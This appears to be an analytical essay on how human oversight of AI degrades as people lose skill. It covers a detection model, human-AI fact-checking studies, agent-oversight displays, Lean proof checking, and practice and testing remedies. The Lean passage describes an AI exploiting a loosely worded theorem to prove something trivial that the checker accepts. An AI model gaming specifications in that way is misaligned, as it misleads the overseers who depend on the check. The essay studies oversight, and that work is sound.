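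Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how an organization could lose its ability to catch errors even if it acts sensibly. In the model, people check work with the help of an automated checker, which sometimes breaks down. The evidence that something is wrong comes from three sources: what an untrained person would notice, what skilled staff add, and what the checker adds. The three amounts add up to a total, *E*. If the organization tolerates false alarms on 5 percent of good work, then:

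share of errors detected = Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets, so more evidence means a higher chance of detection, up to nearly 100 percent.

In their example, staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period, and the organization can replace it by paying for training or by leaving some routine work to people:

skill next period = 0.85 × skill now + skill gained from practice and training

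The organization knows all this, bears the full cost of every missed error, and spends whatever keeps its total costs lowest. The table compares three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checkers, after a long time without a breakdown:

| Evidence from the checker | Evidence from staff skill | Errors detected, checker working | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
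|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the middle row, an untrained person supplies 0.25 units of evidence, so with the checker working the total is 0.25 + 2.46 + 6.25 = 8.96. The square root is 2.99, and subtracting 1.645 leaves about 1.35, which means staff catch 91 percent of errors. Without the checker, the total is only 2.71. Its square root is about 1.645, so the subtraction leaves zero and staff catch half the errors.

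The organization with the best checker has the weakest staff because extra evidence brings diminishing returns. When the checker already catches nearly everything, training people to catch a little more isn't worth the expense. Training them less is not necessarily a mistake, since over a long history that includes breakdowns, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for the one with the worst.

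A checker's breakdowns become dangerous if errors are concentrated in them. A software update, for example, might disable the checker and introduce faults at the same time. Gan and Gan also consider an attacker who waits for the checker to fail. In that case, the organization with the best checker would miss 78.5 percent of errors. Promising to retrain staff at that point doesn't protect the organization immediately. If skill falls by 10 percent a period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, staff must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372 times the skill they need to avoid falling short before the training takes effect.

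The numbers in the example are hypothetical, and nobody has measured them in a real organization. The result depends on staff skill adding something while the checker works. If people mattered only in emergencies, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Some tools make expertise more valuable because experts get more out of them, and the result may not hold for those tools. The model also assumes that the organization notices when the checker has failed. If it doesn't, outcomes could be worse than those in the table.

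A company may have other ways to cope when its checker breaks down. In the example, the organization with the best checker could raise its initial detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 percent by accepting false alarms on 20 percent of good work instead of 5. It might also be able to stop work until the checker is running again, and then its staff would hardly need the old skill. Software companies can often do this by delaying a release, but airlines can't do it once a plane is in the air.

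### How well people check with AI's help

The opposing case is that overseers can manage without much of the old skill. They can often test a result directly, and when they can't, a second AI system may help them find errors.

The best evidence for this comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People recruited online, who were not trained fact-checkers, and an AI fact-checker judged the same 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI's confidence depended on how far its answers agreed across 50 attempts at the same question. For the 280 sentences where no more than 62 percent of its usable answers agreed, the researchers used the people's majority verdict instead.

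| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with the people also shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and people without help were right 71.3 percent of the time. People therefore improved on a system that was much more accurate than they were overall, because its uncertainty indicated where it was likely to be wrong. When people also had the evidence, the combination got about 69 more sentences right than the AI alone.

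The advantage depended on what the assistant showed people, who relied on it too much when it gave its verdict and confidence as well as the evidence. As people became better at checking facts with practice, even evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help began to make them less accurate. A company that tested its assistant on beginners could therefore be giving its experienced staff something useless or harmful.

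The experiment also needed skilled people, because high-quality human raters had decided which sentences were accurate. People helped by an AI don't always do better than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone.

Experts also have trouble catching AI's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's verdicts on teaching videos and had experts check the verdicts. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct verdicts. They caught 51 percent of the errors in which a verdict reported something that wasn't there, but only 40 percent of those in which it missed something. This fits the difference in colonoscopy between rejecting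 an AI's false mark and finding a growth it missed.

The planted errors may have done little damage, because the experts seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21 percent of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17 percent when it was right, so they also benefited little from its correct verdicts.

Making an AI agent's work easier to follow may not help people judge it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking what an agent had done. With the usual long record of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Overseers who become more confident without becoming more accurate could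 be harder to correct.

AI has been more useful where it searches for errors and leaves experts to judge what it finds. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVERIFY, a system that looks for possible errors in a piece of research, then tries to separate serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. It found errors in published papers that the papers' authors confirmed. It also helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a branch of mathematics that connects number theory with other fields, and experts confirmed those results.

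An expert can often settle a specific objection faster than they can search an entire paper for errors. OSVERIFY could reject a correct solution before any expert sees it, so its designers limit how often it may do this. When it finds nothing wrong, the expert still has to decide whether the work is correct or the system has missed an error.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the strongest case for checking work without the skill to produce it. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If an AI system writes a 100,000-line proof in Lean's language, the program can check the steps far more reliably than a tired human reader, so a mathematician doesn't have to follow the argument or be able to find it.

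The mathematician still has to make sure that the AI has proved the right thing. Suppose she wants a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The statement in the file reads: "For every number N, there are two primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most two." This doesn't require p and q to be different, so the AI can choose the same prime twice. It then only has to prove that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid did more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would correctly accept the proof, although it doesn't show that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two.

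To catch this, she needs to know what primes are and how to read a formal statement, but not how to prove anything about primes. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the whole proof, though a statement that relies on dozens of unfamiliar definitions can be hard even for a specialist. Running the checker again won't help, because it would check the same statement.

Few other jobs allow a check this complete. Tests can show that a program gives the right answer in particular cases, but somebody has to choose those cases. A hospital can't specify in advance exactly what makes a diagnosis correct for every patient, so a doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis needs more of the skill required to make one.

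### Remedies and their costs

Nuclear power and aviation have specific rules on recent practice. To keep an active license in the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, about a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. American airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

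These rules require a set amount of practice, which is easier to measure than skill. A pilot could satisfy the landing rule without ever navigating by radio beacon, one of the skills that experienced pilots in the simulator study had not been practicing. Voluntary practice is harder to monitor. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and three years later a government auditor found that the agency had no good way to know how often they did.

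Keeping workers in practice sacrifices some of the speed an employer bought the machine to gain. In Gan and Gan's example, an organization with the best checker would spend about 15 percent more if it had to keep enough skill to catch half of all errors during a breakdown. Organizations with the two weaker checkers would spend nothing extra, because they already kept that much skill. Training exercises may be cheaper than routine work as a form of practice. In medicine, simulator training with deliberate practice has taught some skills better than traditional clinical training. However, exercises may not include the unusual cases that come up in ordinary work.

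An employer could instead reserve some cases for people. If it reserves those the AI is unsure about, accuracy may improve immediately, as in DeepMind's experiment. But its staff would then see mostly hard cases and might lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Choosing cases at random would avoid this but lead to more mistakes. Giving 100 random sentences to one person instead of the AI would add about 13 errors, based on the experiment's figures.

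It is also unclear how well reserving some cases for work without AI preserves skill. The Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate on those still fell. The experiments on fact-checking and teaching videos did not test this, because their participants were not trying to preserve an old skill.

Periodic tests would show whether any of this was working. American reactor operators take an operating test every year and practice responding to abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Software engineers have long planted faults in programs to see whether their tests catch them. Gan and Gan suggest planting faults to test people who oversee AI, both with and without the automated checker.

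A good test takes a lot of time. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 cases containing errors and 100 without would distinguish a group that catches half of all errors from one that catches 90 percent, but would not reliably detect the loss of skill over a single period. At ten minutes a case, one person would need more than 33 hours to finish it. An employer could spread the cases across a team, but would learn less about each member. Either way, the test would measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

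Practice and testing don't make a bored person pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses in an agent's work, rotating overseers between tasks, and teaching them to recognize fatigue. In experiments by other researchers, people relied less on AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing its advice. Deciding first takes more time and may be impractical when an agent asks for permission every minute.

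Outside checkers could help an organization that has lost its own expertise, if they can arrive in time. Checking takes at least another person's time, and the checkers may not be independent if they use the same AI system or faulty reference book as the organization. Academic conferences have relied on outside reviewers for decades, but it can be hard to find enough senior ones. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, rose by 60 percent. ICLR more than doubled its list of reviewers in the first year of a rule requiring authors to help with reviewing. The rule did not cover area chairs, the senior people who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number rose by only 32 percent, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12.
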